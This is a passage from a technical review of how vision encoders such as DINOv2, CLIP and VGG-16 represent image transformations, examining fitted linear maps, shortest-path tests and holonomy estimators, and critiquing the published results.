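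These figures exaggerate the difference. The networks for changes to the whole image learned from 8,000 photographs, while those for objects had only 800, and an object usually fills only part of the frame. Changing an object's colour is a fairer comparison, since it used the same 800 photographs. The learned direction for colour was right for 75 to 86 per cent of steps, a higher share than for growth or entry in each of the three encoders. So the photometric change seems to have been modestly more regular.

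The size of the response doesn't follow the same division. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) reports that a CLIP model's embeddings moved little under changes in brightness and contrast, but also little under horizontal flips and shifts in perspective. It found larger movements for blur and random colour changes. Blur can thus move an embedding far but predictably.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that rotating an image in its plane changed its embedding in every encoder tested. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and rotated images decreased with the angle, fastest in DINOv2 and more slowly in SigLIP and in the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. These changes are compatible with linear equivariance, but the linear maps that Lyu and colleagues fitted to DINOv2 predicted the effect of shifting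 an image better than the effect of rotating it.

DINOv2's training may contribute to this. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) explains that DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 train on several altered versions of the same image. The alterations it lists include random crops, flips, colour changes, blur and solarisation (which inverts bright tones). Rotation is not on the list, so training does less to make the network invariant to it. But training on an alteration doesn't guarantee invariance. Rashtchian and colleagues found that SimCLR, which also learns from altered versions of images, remained sensitive to blur even after training on blurred images.

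For changes of viewpoint, *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared newer encoders by how well their features identify the parts of an object from different angles. DINOv3 did best, followed by DINOv2 and the original DINO, while SigLIP 2 did substantially worse. This ranks the encoders by how stable their features are, but a stable embedding can still follow a path that isn't straight. If turning an object moves its embedding only a short distance, a user may be able to ignore the change without knowing the shape of the path. Correcting a larger movement would require sweeping the viewpoint for enough objects to show whether their embeddings move in the same directions.

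## Linear maps fitted between original and transformed inputs

Parameter sweeps can't rule out linear equivariance, because one matrix can move embeddings along curves and in hundreds of directions. To test for it, a researcher embeds many inputs before and after the transformation, fits one matrix that maps each original embedding to its transformed counterpart, and measures the matrix's errors on held-out inputs.

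Let zᵢ be the embedding of xᵢ and zᵢ′ the embedding of Txᵢ, each after subtracting the mean of its set. The matrix that minimises the sum of ‖Mzᵢ − zᵢ′‖² is

M = (Σ zᵢ′zᵢᵀ)(Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ)⁻¹,

and a constant term accounts for the difference between the two means. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the second sum before inverting it, which limits overfitting.

A stricter test allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. Finding the best one is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If the singular value decomposition of Σ zᵢ′zᵢᵀ is USVᵀ, the solution is Q = UVᵀ.

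An R-squared relative to the mean is informative only alongside that of the identity map, which predicts that the transformation leaves each embedding unchanged. If the original and transformed embeddings have equal variance and an overall correlation of c, the identity map has an R-squared of 2c − 1, or 0.8 when c is 0.9.

### Undoing a flip inside AlexNet

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this test and first applied it to HOG descriptors. They fitted matrices with about a million entries to 1,000 training images, so ordinary least squares overfitted badly. Least squares failed even for a 180-degree rotation of the image, which, like mirroring, has an exact linear map. Allowing each output to depend on only five inputs recovered that map.

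They then tested AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. They gave the network a transformed image, applied a fitted linear map to the output of one layer, and passed the result through the remaining layers. The map moved each feature to its original place in the image and then applied the same small linear filter at every position. The table gives the percentage of images the network misclassified. It misclassified 43% of untransformed images.

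| Layer where the map acts | Vertical flip | 90-degree rotation | Shrinking to 71 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 75 | 75 | 61 |
| 1 | 43 | 44 | 45 |
| 2 | 46 | 46 | 48 |
| 3 | 46 | 47 | 49 |
| 4 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| 5 | 51 | 53 | 50 |

A map after the first layer repaired nearly all the damage from a rotation, and one after the fifth repaired about two-thirds. The deeper layers are probably harder to correct because they are more specialised for the training images, which are rarely upside down.

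These maps meet a weaker condition than linear equivariance. Lenc and Vedaldi trained them to restore the right class label, so training did not penalise errors in directions that don't affect the later layers' output. From the third layer on, maps trained to reproduce the features themselves did so more accurately but led to worse classification. The weaker condition is enough for someone who only wants a classifier to work on rotated images.

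The fitted maps also showed which channels a transformation leaves unchanged, because those channels are best predicted by themselves. In the fifth layer, 255 of 256 channels were approximately invariant to a horizontal flip, compared with 18 per cent for a vertical flip and 22 per cent for a 90-degree rotation.

Linear maps can save computing time as well. To estimate the tilt of a cat's head, a program can transform the features for each candidate angle instead of rotating the image and running the network again. With fifth-layer features, this was 12 times faster, though the average error rose from 10.1 to 13.4 degrees.

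### DINOv2 and the orthogonal test

Lyu and colleagues ran both versions of the test on DINOv2's base model. For each transformation, they rendered 3,000 pairs of images of a scanned object and used the final class token, a 768-number summary of the whole image. The scores are R-squared on held-out pairs, relative to the mean.

| Transformation | Any matrix | Orthogonal matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shift, 10 pixels | 0.79 | 0.51 |
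| Horizontal shift, 50 pixels | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal shift, 30 pixels each way | 0.71 | −0.06 |
| In-plane rotation, 30 degrees | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| In-plane rotation, 90 degrees | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Rotation in depth about Y, 30 degrees | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Rotation in depth about Y, 90 degrees | 0.27 | −0.25 |

They interpret the negative scores as proof that no valid linear operator exists for rotation in depth. But the first column contains linear operators that do better than the mean for the same rotations. The diagonal shift also has a negative orthogonal score, although their theory treats shifts as the easy transformations and an unrestricted matrix reaches 0.71.

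An orthogonal matrix can score below zero because it can't shrink its predictions. Suppose a single number has the same variance before and after the transformation, and the two values have a correlation of 0.4. The least-squares prediction multiplies the first value by 0.4 and has an R-squared of 0.16. An orthogonal map in one dimension can only multiply by 1 or −1, and the better choice, 1, scores 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. The same algebra applies in 768 dimensions, so if the poses before and after a rotation are equally varied, shrinking the output of the orthogonal matrix for the 90-degree rotation in depth by the best factor would raise its score from −0.25 to about 0.14.

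A transformation can act linearly on embeddings and still score badly when the fitted matrix must be orthogonal. If turning an object moves its embedding around an ellipse five times as long as it is wide, some matrix exactly predicts the embedding after a quarter-turn, by stretching one axis and compressing the other. The best orthogonal matrix scores −0.23. Rescaling the coordinates can turn the ellipse into a circle and the map into a rotation, so the negative score here reflects the choice of coordinates rather than a failure of linearity.

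The scores for unrestricted matrices are probably too low as well. With an 80/20 split, each fit had 2,400 training pairs and 769 coefficients for every output. In unregularised regression on Gaussian data, this would make the held-out error about 1.47 times that of the best possible linear map. Correcting for this would raise the score from 0.79 to roughly 0.85 for the 10-pixel shift, from 0.45 to roughly 0.62 for the 90-degree in-plane rotation, and from 0.27 to roughly 0.50 for the 90-degree rotation in depth. These estimates are rough because embeddings aren't Gaussian, but rendering more images would be an easy way to check them.

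The order of the three transformations would stay the same, and even the best linear map would leave about half the variance unexplained for rotation in depth. For shifts, the unexplained variance is about as large at 10 pixels as at 50. A shorter shift should be easier to predict on a smooth path, so this variance may come from the same pixel-scale jitter that disturbs fine parameter sweeps.

Linear maps can fit in-plane rotation much better on simpler images. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) fitted a single matrix M to drawings with four shapes in four positions, requiring M to predict a quarter-turn, M² a half-turn and M³ a three-quarter turn. The matrix explained more than 97 per cent of the variance in the embeddings of a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs. Such drawings may make the task easy. If each shape in each position adds its own vector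 to the embedding, a quarter-turn replaces one set of vectors with another, which a matrix can do. The scanned objects, by contrast, appeared in random 3D poses, and because the lighting was fixed, even an in-plane turn changed their shading.

### Twenty steps in a row

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether fitted maps compose as the transformations do. They fitted a separate linear map to each of six basic moves, then tested the maps on random sequences of up to 20 steps with seven objects. They started from the embedding of the first image, applied the maps in sequence without using the images in between, and compared the result with the embedding of the final image.

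The three sets of moves were shifts of 20 pixels, shifts combined with in-plane rotations, and rotations of 30 degrees about three axes in space. The prediction error was 5.73 to 17.72 times higher for 3D rotations than for shifts, depending on the network. The next table gives the error after 5 and 20 steps divided by the variance of the target embeddings, so a value of 1 is no better than predicting the mean.

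| Network | Shifts | Shifts and in-plane rotations | 3D rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base | 0.09, 0.19 | 0.22, 0.34 | 0.60, 0.75 |
| ViT, base | 0.06, 0.15 | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03, 0.09 | 0.22, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.84 |

Larger models did little better. For 3D rotations after five steps, the error was 0.55 in the largest DINOv2 model and 0.60 in the base model. Lyu and colleagues connect this to their theorem that a network of fixed depth can't represent 3D rotation, but the theorem doesn't hold, for the reasons given earlier.

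A simpler explanation is that the maps for 3D rotation were poor from the first step. Least squares shrinks uncertain predictions towards the mean, and applying such a map repeatedly shrinks them further, so the error has to approach 1 even without other sources of error. Most of the error for 3D rotations was present after five steps. Between 5 and 20 steps, the error for 3D rotations grew by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, while the error for shifts grew by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6.

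Dividing the error by the variance of the targets also favours shifts. This variance includes the differences between the seven objects, which a map can predict by preserving the object's identity. If shifts move embeddings less than 3D rotations do, these differences make up more of the variance for shifts, which lowers their relative error. Dividing by the error of the identity map instead would remove this advantage.

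It is also unclear whether the sequence of maps amounts to repeated matrix multiplication, because the paper's appendix gives each map an input twice as long as an embedding and doesn't say what the second half contains. Lyu and colleagues could test composition more directly with their single-step fits. They already have matrices for rotations of 30, 60 and 90 degrees about the same axis, so they could check whether the cube of the 30-degree matrix predicts as well as the 90-degree matrix.

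### Missing information or too simple a map?

A linear map can fail because the embedding lacks the necessary information or because the relationship isn't linear. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, separates the two. Let m(z) be the average of z′ over all inputs whose original embedding is z, which is the best prediction that any function of z can make. The smallest error of a linear map is then

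E‖z′ − m(z)‖² + min over M of E‖Mz − m(z)‖².

The first term is the error due to information that the embedding doesn't contain, and the second is the error added by restricting the map to a matrix. For example, if z is a single number u from a standard normal distribution and z′ is (u² − 1)/√2, the first term is zero because u determines z′ exactly, but no linear map predicts z′ better than its mean does.

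The first term is unavoidable when unfamiliar objects rotate in depth, because the original image doesn't show their hidden surfaces. The DINOv2 tests were easier because each fit was trained and tested on the same objects, and every pose gave a different image. A flexible enough function could in principle identify the pose from the image and use what it had learned in training about the hidden side.

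Hidden surfaces are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. If they were, R-squared would also be much lower for 90-degree turns than for 30-degree turns, because much less of the visible surface stays in view. But it fell only from 0.32 to 0.27. Either the class token contains too little information about pose, or it contains the information in a form that a matrix can't use. Fitting a small nonlinear network to the same pairs would help distinguish these two explanations.

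Other experiments show that DINOv2 does encode pose, though more clearly elsewhere in the network. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* used a classic psychology test in which people see two pictures of a block figure and decide whether the second shows the same figure rotated or its mirror image. The paper trained a small nonlinear network to make this decision from pairs of frozen embeddings, using 20,000 pairs for each type of task. The embeddings came from four families of vision transformer: supervised ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

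When both views had the same elevation, every model did better than chance at some layer. Accuracy usually peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the end. It was much lower with the class token than with the average over image patches. Lyu and colleagues used the class token of the final layer, so they may have tested one of the least favourable representations. With unrestricted 3D rotations, only the largest DINOv3 model had any success, and only around layer 18.

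The same paper plotted the embeddings of one block figure, rotated through a full circle, on their first two principal components. The embeddings formed a smooth loop in layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 model but not in layer 3. A matrix that represents rotation about one axis would produce such loops, but so could many nonlinear encoders, and a test on one object can't show whether the same matrix works for others.

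Reading pose from an embedding is different from predicting how the embedding moves. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares predicting attributes from embeddings with predicting embeddings from attributes, using 20,000 photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. Linear readouts from CLIP embeddings predicted the attributes with an R-squared of 0.41. A linear function of the attributes explained only 0.19 of the variance in the embeddings, whereas the best 40 directions would have explained 0.69.

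### Maps for grids of features

A network can represent an image as a grid of vectors for its different parts, rather than as one summary vector. A geometric transformation of the image then partly rearranges the grid. *What DINO saw* (2026) transformed images, moved DINOv2's vectors back to their original places, and applied a linear classifier that labels the object at each position. The classifier's score, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, was 0.762 on untouched images and 0.760 after a shift. It fell to 0.456 after a 90-degree rotation and 0.476 after a vertical flip. Rearranging the grid was therefore enough for shifts, but rotations and flips also changed the vectors themselves.

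Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026), in *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, asked whether one matrix, applied at every position after the rearrangement, could account for that remaining change. They also tested colour changes, masked regions and edits by an image generator, such as turning on a car's headlights. For comparison, they trained three more flexible models, the largest of which was a four-layer transformer that could combine information from the whole grid.

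In the supervised networks ConvNeXt and SwinV2, the single matrix often did nearly as well as the transformer, especially in deeper layers. Results for DINOv3 were less consistent. The matrix worked best for changes to the whole image and worst for masks and added objects, where a model needs information about what surrounds each position.

Even if the matrix predicts displacements almost as well as a transformer does, both may predict them poorly. In a separate analysis, Krey and colleagues found that the predicted displacements pointed in the right direction for changes to the whole image but much less so for local edits. Both kinds of model also underestimated how much the displacements differed in size.

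They also report that the constant term b hardly matters, since Mx and Mx + b point in almost the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9992. This doesn't rule out a shared displacement. Mx contains the original vector x, which may be far longer than the displacement, so b should be compared with (M − I)x. Even with a cosine of 0.9992, b could be about 4 per cent as long as Mx, which could be a large part of a small displacement.

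Sun found that linear maps got worse with depth. The experiment fitted ridge-regularised matrices from the features of original photographs to the features of the same photographs after a 90-degree change of hue or a blur. It then measured how closely the network's output from the mapped features matched its output for the altered photograph. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than the identity baseline, which leaves the features unchanged.

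| Network and change | Early layer | Second depth | Third depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, hue | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, blur | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DINOv2, hue | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| DINOv2, blur | 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.40 |

At a fourth, deeper point, the scores for ResNet-50 were 0.10 for hue and 0.05 for blur. These declines are compatible with Krey and colleagues' findings, because they compared the matrix with more flexible models, not with using no map. In Sun's tests, adding a small convolutional correction to the matrix also made little difference at most layers. So a matrix can be close to the best available map in a deep layer and still be of little use.

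Sun also warns against relying on geometric scores alone. At 15 of 42 places in the networks, a random orthogonal matrix scored best on a measure of agreement with the true change of hue, even though it gave worse output than applying no correction.

### Moved or lost?

A fitted map can score badly for a layer that has only rearranged its features if the researcher doesn't allow for the rearrangement. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) proposes two scores that distinguish preserving information from keeping its layout unchanged, without requiring the researcher to specify the transformation. The method treats each position in a layer's grid as a variable and each channel of each image as an observation. After discarding minor components, it applies CCA to the values from the original and transformed images, which gives pairs of weight vectors wᵢ and vᵢ with correlations ρᵢ.

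The equivariance score is the average of the ρᵢ, and it is high if the transformed grid is a linear function of the original, even if everything has moved. The invariance score is the average of ρᵢ|cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|, which is high only if the same positions also keep the same weights. When Lin and colleagues artificially shifted, scaled or rotated a grid, equivariance stayed above 0.85 while invariance dropped sharply.

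They applied the scores to ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, using rotations of up to 15 degrees with small shifts and changes of scale. Equivariance fell with depth from about 0.95, and invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Both settled within the first ten passes through the training data.

Training on images altered in the same ways raised both equivariance and invariance. In the deeper layers, equivariance was about 0.62 with this augmentation and 0.45 without it. In the deepest layer, invariance was 0.41 with it and 0.28 without it. So augmentation made the network more tolerant of these changes without discarding information about position. It also raised both scores in the encoder of a network that labels every pixel.

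In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, by contrast, equivariance rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 in the middle layers and ended at 0.47, while invariance stayed between 0.03 and 0.06. Removing or scrambling the signals that encode each patch's position reduced average equivariance from 0.56 to about 0.46.

The equivariance results are easier to trust than the invariance results. As printed, the invariance formula compares weights that refer to two separately computed sets of components. The signs and order of these components can differ even when the grids are nearly identical, which would lower the cosine similarity. Converting the weights back to grid positions before comparing them would fix this.

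Chance also contributes more to measured invariance when the grid is small. In a typical ResNet-18 for 32-pixel images, the grid shrinks from 32 × 32 positions to 4 × 4. Random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.025 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.20 in 16, so part of the rise in invariance with depth would occur even if the weights were unrelated. For the transformer's 196 patches, the average is 0.057. Multiplying this by correlations of about 0.5 gives roughly 0.03, which is only just below the transformer's measured invariance.

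### Colour changes as reflections and rotations

Colour is a promising case for linear maps because some colour changes are already linear in the pixels. Swapping the red and blue channels, for example, only reorders the three numbers at each pixel. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) looked for the corresponding operation in SigLIP2, an image encoder trained partly to match pictures with text. They fitted one orthogonal matrix to the patch vectors of 1,024 photographs and applied it to every patch vector of new photographs. To see the result, they trained a separate network to reconstruct images from SigLIP2's features.

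The reconstructions had red and blue swapped and looked almost the same as reconstructions from photographs whose channels had been swapped. The identity matrix would have left the colours as they were, so the fitted matrix clearly captured much of the change. But the evidence is visual, and the images would not show errors in the lengths of the feature vectors, which the reconstruction network ignores. The network may also produce plausible images despite other errors.

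An orthogonal matrix that returns the original vector when applied twice is a reflection, although the paper calls these matrices rotations. It leaves some directions unchanged and reverses the rest, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Allakhverdov and colleagues found eigenvalues close to these values even when they fitted an unrestricted matrix. This is good evidence that the operation undoes itself, but not that it is orthogonal, since a reflection has the same eigenvalues even if its unchanged and reversed directions are not perpendicular. The reversed directions make up the deformation subspace. Projecting them out would remove the effect of the exchange, along with any other information they hold.

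To test composition, the researchers fitted a matrix for reducing the blue channel to 90 per cent, then applied it 4, 8 and 12 times. Blue faded progressively, as expected, since 12 reductions should leave about 28 per cent of it (0.9¹²). A matrix can also add colour to the features of a black-and-white photograph. This worked reliably for grass, sky and skin, whose colours are predictable, but a matrix can't recover a particular car's colour if it can't be inferred from the grey image.

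Continuous changes of hue have a partly similar structure. When Sun rotated the hue of rendered shapes through a full circle, the first two frequencies accounted for 84 to 88 per cent of the movement in each network's features, and different shapes moved in nearly the same planes. This is close to the sum of circular motions that linear equivariance requires. Untrained networks had an even more regular structure, so much of the regularity comes from the pixels and the architecture.

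However, the size of the circles depended on the shape. At all five places tested, the best single map did worse than leaving the features unchanged for starting colours left out of the fit. Separate maps for 40-degree segments of the colour circle did between 1.6 and 15.9 times better than no change. Choosing the right map requires estimating the current hue from the features, so the complete correction is no longer linear.

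## Shortest paths and closed loops in embedding space

Parameter sweeps and fitted maps start with transformed images and examine their embeddings. Hénaff and Simoncelli worked in the opposite direction. They took two images that differ by a known transformation, looked for the shortest path between their embeddings, and generated a sequence of images whose embeddings follow that path. If the network straightens the transformation, the sequence should show it happening gradually. For a sideways shift, the object should slide across the frame instead of fading out in one place and fading in at another.

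### Finding the path

Let x₀ and x_N be the two images and x₁, …, x_{N−1} the frames between them. Hénaff and Simoncelli used N = 10. They minimise the path energy,

E = Σ ‖f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)‖², summed over n = 1, …, N.

The path's length L satisfies L² ≤ N E, with equality only if all the steps are equally long. Minimising the energy E therefore favours a short path with evenly spaced frames. If the two embeddings are a distance D apart, the energy can't fall below D²/N, the value for a straight path with equal steps.

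Path energy alone doesn't determine the images, because a network can give the same embedding to many different images. In the extreme case of an embedding that is invariant to the transformation, x₀ and x_N have the same embedding, and any sequence that keeps this embedding has zero energy. From the sequences with the lowest energy, the test therefore selects the one with the lowest energy in pixels, Σ ‖xₙ − xₙ₋₁‖². The optimisation has three steps:

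1. Start with a cross-fade between the two images, which has the lowest possible pixel energy.
2. Adjust the frames by gradient descent, for 10,000 iterations, to minimise the energy of their embeddings.
3. Find the direction that reduces the pixel energy, remove its component along the gradient of the embedding energy, and take a small step. Then minimise the embedding energy again, and repeat until the frames settle.

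Two simple representations fail the test for opposite reasons. Raw pixels are not invariant enough. When they are the embedding, the cross-fade is already the shortest path, so the middle frame of a shift looks like a double exposure. The absolute values of an image's Fourier coefficients are too invariant, because they stay the same both when the image shifts and when each frequency shifts by a different amount. The second criterion then selects a sequence that changes the pixels less than a real shift would, and its frames contain frequencies that have moved inconsistently.

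An older test is to generate a single image with the same embedding as the original and see whether people can tell the two apart. This detects only excessive invariance. Raw pixels used as an embedding always pass, because the only image with the same pixels is the original.

### Smoother pooling in VGG-16

Hénaff and Simoncelli tested the features after the third pooling stage of VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. Each pooling stage halves the resolution of a feature grid by keeping the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. The transformations were an 8-pixel horizontal shift, a 4-degree rotation and a 10 per cent dilation. In an image 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for VGG, the rotation moves content at the middle of an edge by about 8 pixels and the dilation moves it by about 11, so the three changes are similar in size.

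The network failed on all three. The middle frames looked like double exposures, and details jumped between positions instead of moving smoothly. Hénaff and Simoncelli attributed this to aliasing. Pooling samples the features too coarsely to represent their fine detail, so a small shift can change which details survive. They replaced the maximum with L2 pooling,

√(g ∗ x²),

which squares the features, blurs them with a smooth 6 × 6 window g, and takes the square root. This is similar to the combination of absolute values and averaging that makes the scattering transform stable. With L2 pooling, the generated sequences closely followed the true shift, rotation and dilation. Hénaff and Simoncelli suggested that a network retrained with this pooling might also recognise objects better, but they didn't test that.

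The 8-pixel shift also illustrates the difference between a straight path and linear equivariance. After three halvings of resolution, neighbouring cells of the feature grid are 8 pixels apart in the image. Shifting the image by 8 pixels therefore moves every feature by exactly one cell, except near the edges, whichever kind of pooling the network uses. A simple matrix relates the two embeddings almost perfectly, even in the original VGG-16. That network fails to produce a straight path because of how the embedding changes at the shifts in between.

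Deeper layers respond to larger areas of the image, which alone might explain why they handle a shift better than raw pixels do. To test this, Hénaff and Simoncelli enlarged the pooling windows to 36 × 36 after the first stage and 18 × 18 after the second, so that all three stages responded to areas of about the same size. The sequences still improved with depth, which suggests the additional nonlinear layers help too.

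They also took five frames from the film *Melancholia* and generated a sequence from the first to the last. The sequence reproduced most of the camera's movement, but the woven cane of a chair slid backwards. The weave had moved by more than half the distance between repeats, so a small backward movement matched the final frame as well as the real, larger forward movement.

These results come from small transformations of a handful of images, using a network from 2014, and people judged the results by eye. One plot, however, measures a path directly. With L2 pooling, the embeddings of a shifting image stayed close to the straight line between the endpoints, much closer than the embeddings of a cross-fade did.

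### Reading a pass or a failure

A network can pass the test even if the transformation moves embeddings along a curve, because the frames must be real images and their embeddings may not lie on the straight line between the endpoints. Suppose that all embeddings lie on a circle and a shift moves them round it. After a third of a turn, the arc is 21 per cent longer than the chord, but no image has an embedding on the chord between its two ends. The arc is therefore the shortest available path, and the generated sequence shows the true shift.

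The same problem limits one of the method's claimed advantages. Hénaff and Simoncelli state that invertible affine changes to the embedding don't affect the generated sequences. This is true if the straight line is reachable, because these changes keep straight lines straight. But if the embeddings lie on a curved surface, stretching one axis can change which route across it is shortest, and therefore the generated sequence.

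Failures can mislead too. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered images to match the embeddings of unrelated images in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. With a normally trained network, the altered image looked almost unchanged but had nearly the same embedding as its target. If such small alterations can move an embedding anywhere, a cross-fade with a little added noise can follow a straight line between almost any two embeddings. The second criterion would then rank this cross-fade above the true transformation, which changes more pixels, even if that transformation also moves the embedding in a perfectly straight line.

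Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, reduced this problem. Engstrom and colleagues chose points on the line between two images' embeddings and searched for images with those embeddings. With adversarially trained networks, the search found plausible intermediate images. But the two images in each pair were unrelated, so there was no true transformation to compare the results with.

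No one seems to have published a repeat of Hénaff and Simoncelli's test on CLIP, DINOv2 or other current encoders. The plenoptic notebook *Representational Geodesic* provides an open-source version, but its demonstration also uses VGG-16 and stops after 25 iterations. According to the notebook, the method is still under construction and may not find the most informative path.

*Readout Representation* (2025) reports that optimising images to match CLIP's features is unstable and often produces a single flat colour. DINOv2's features may be easier to turn back into images, because *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) uses a trained decoder to do this. A researcher could decode points along the line between the embeddings of an original and a rotated image, and check whether the decoded images show a rotation. But a decoder trained on real photographs may produce a plausible picture even where the line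 passes through features that no real image has, which would hide the failure.

*Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space* (Yu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) computes shortest paths inside the image generator Stable Diffusion and compares them with video clips. It defines distance so that routes through probable images are shorter. The paths therefore describe which images are probable under the generator, not how an encoder responds to a transformation.

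When the transformed images are already available, comparing the path energy of the true sequence with D²/N directly measures how straight and evenly spaced the path is. This requires no generated images, so small adversarial alterations do not affect the result.

### What a loop can detect

A sweep of one factor can miss how two factors interact. Suppose s is brightness, t is hue, and the embedding contains the coordinates (s, t, st). Changing either factor alone moves the embedding along a straight line, but the brightness line has direction (1, 0, t), which depends on the hue. A loop that brightens the image, changes its hue, darkens it again and restores the hue can detect this interaction.

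The embedding ends where it started because the image does. The change appears in directions carried along the loop. For example, an arrow at the North Pole of a globe points down a meridian. Someone carries it to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, without ever turning it relative to the surface. It returns pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction. On a flat sheet, it would return pointing in its original direction.

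Mathematicians call this leftover rotation *holonomy*. On a surface, a small loop rotates the arrow by approximately the curvature times the area it encloses. In the brightness and hue example, a square loop with sides of 0.1 near the origin turns the arrow by about 0.6 degrees.

Some bending that shows up in a path can also be undetectable with a loop. A sheet of paper rolled into a half-cylinder has curved paths, but an arrow carried round a small loop on it comes back pointing the same way, because rolling the paper doesn't stretch it.

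### An estimator that returns zero

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, proposed a way to measure this rotation in image classifiers. "Gauge-invariant" means that the result should not depend on the choice of coordinates for the embedding. The method works as follows:

1. Embed a pool of 2,048 images and standardise the features. The theory equalises the variance in every direction, while the experiments rescale each feature separately.
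2. Around a test image, choose a plane in pixel space from the main directions of variation among its 512 nearest training images. Place 12 images on a small circle in that plane.
3. For each pair of neighbouring images on the circle, find the pool embeddings closest to the midpoint of the pair's embeddings, usually 128 or 192 of them, and subtract their weighted mean.
4. Within the leading q directions of this cloud, find the rotation Rᵢ that best aligns the cloud for the first image with the cloud for the second. Leave all other directions unchanged.
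5. Multiply the rotations round the circle to get H, and report h = ‖H − I‖ / (2√p), where p is the number of features and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The score h is 0 if nothing has rotated and 1 if every direction has reversed. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis prove that h is 0 for any affine encoder, but their proof applies to every other encoder too, because the fourth step compares a cloud with itself. Both clouds are the same pool embeddings with the same mean subtracted, and the published algorithm explicitly sets them equal. If X is this cloud, restricted to the leading q directions, and W holds the weights of its points, the Procrustes solution comes from XᵀWX, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The best rotation is therefore the identity whenever the cloud varies in all q directions. The images on the circle affect only which pool embeddings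 the method selects.

The reported values are consistent with this. The table gives h multiplied by 10⁷ for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The loops for the trained networks have radius 0.1.

| Network and loop | h × 10⁷ |
|---|---|
| MNIST, network made linear | 3.3 |
| MNIST, loop of zero size | 3.1 |
| MNIST, first hidden layer | 6.4 |
| MNIST, second hidden layer | 28.6 |
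| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, first block | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, second block | 4.5 |

The first two values should be exactly zero, but they are about as large as most of the others. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.1 for a linear network and 0.4 for a tiny loop, so this background level varies between experiments. If all of the score for the first hidden layer came from rotation in one plane, the angle would be about a thousandth of a degree. Single-precision rounding errors are large enough to produce such values.

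Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also tried selecting separate neighbours for the two images in each pair, and h jumped to 0.222. They treat this as a failure of the estimator, which is reasonable because the fit then pairs embeddings of unrelated images, so the two clouds have no meaningful correspondence. The version with shared neighbours compares identical clouds.

A working estimator would apply the same small changes δⱼ to every image on the loop and find the rotation that best aligns the vectors f(xᵢ + δⱼ) − f(xᵢ) with f(xᵢ₊₁ + δⱼ) − f(xᵢ₊₁). For an affine encoder, these two sets of vectors are identical, so the rotation is zero. For other encoders, they can differ, and the rotation left after a full loop would depend on how the encoder's response changes around it.

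### Loop size and robustness

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis report that h increases with the radius of the loop. On MNIST, the increase is clear above a radius of about 0.02. Below that, h stays near 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than its value for a loop of zero size. For the second block of ResNet-18, the 95 per cent interval for the slope at small radii includes zero. Changing the radius also affects which neighbours the method selects, and therefore the rounding errors, so even a clear trend wouldn't establish that the embedding is curved.

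They also compared h with robustness in four versions of ResNet-18 trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. The correlation between h and accuracy on images altered by a one-step adversarial attack was 0.94. It falls to 0.27 without the adversarially trained version, which classified 68 per cent of attacked images correctly but only 12 per cent of untouched ones, barely above the 10 per cent expected by chance. An attack meant to cause errors should not raise accuracy by 56 percentage points, so something probably went wrong in training or evaluation. When Sevetlidis and Pavlidis analysed 20 training runs and accounted for accuracy on untouched images, h had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.28 with robustness to attacks, and 0.03 with robustness to blur, noise and colour changes.

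Their most suggestive result comes from moving one digit by a pixel in each of four directions, returning it to its starting position. A network with max pooling and zero padding had an h of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 360 times that of a network designed to respond consistently to shifts. This would fit Hénaff and Simoncelli's finding about max pooling, but the estimator should still return zero for both networks. One possible explanation, which a test on one image can't rule out, is that the pooled network's features barely vary in some directions, so rounding errors can determine the fitted rotation there.

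### Curvature inside a language model

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) examines how one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B transforms the model's internal vectors. Richards moved a vector round a small circle and used the layer's derivatives to calculate how the layer transformed the circle's plane at each point. Projecting directions from each transformed plane onto the next, all the way round, gives a 2 × 2 matrix T that describes their total change. This method avoids comparing a cloud with itself.

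In a check on eight loops, the measured rotation grew as the radius raised to a power between 1.989 and 2.005. The power should be 2 if the rotation equals curvature times area, so this is good evidence that the layer's response is curved and that the measurement isn't just rounding error.

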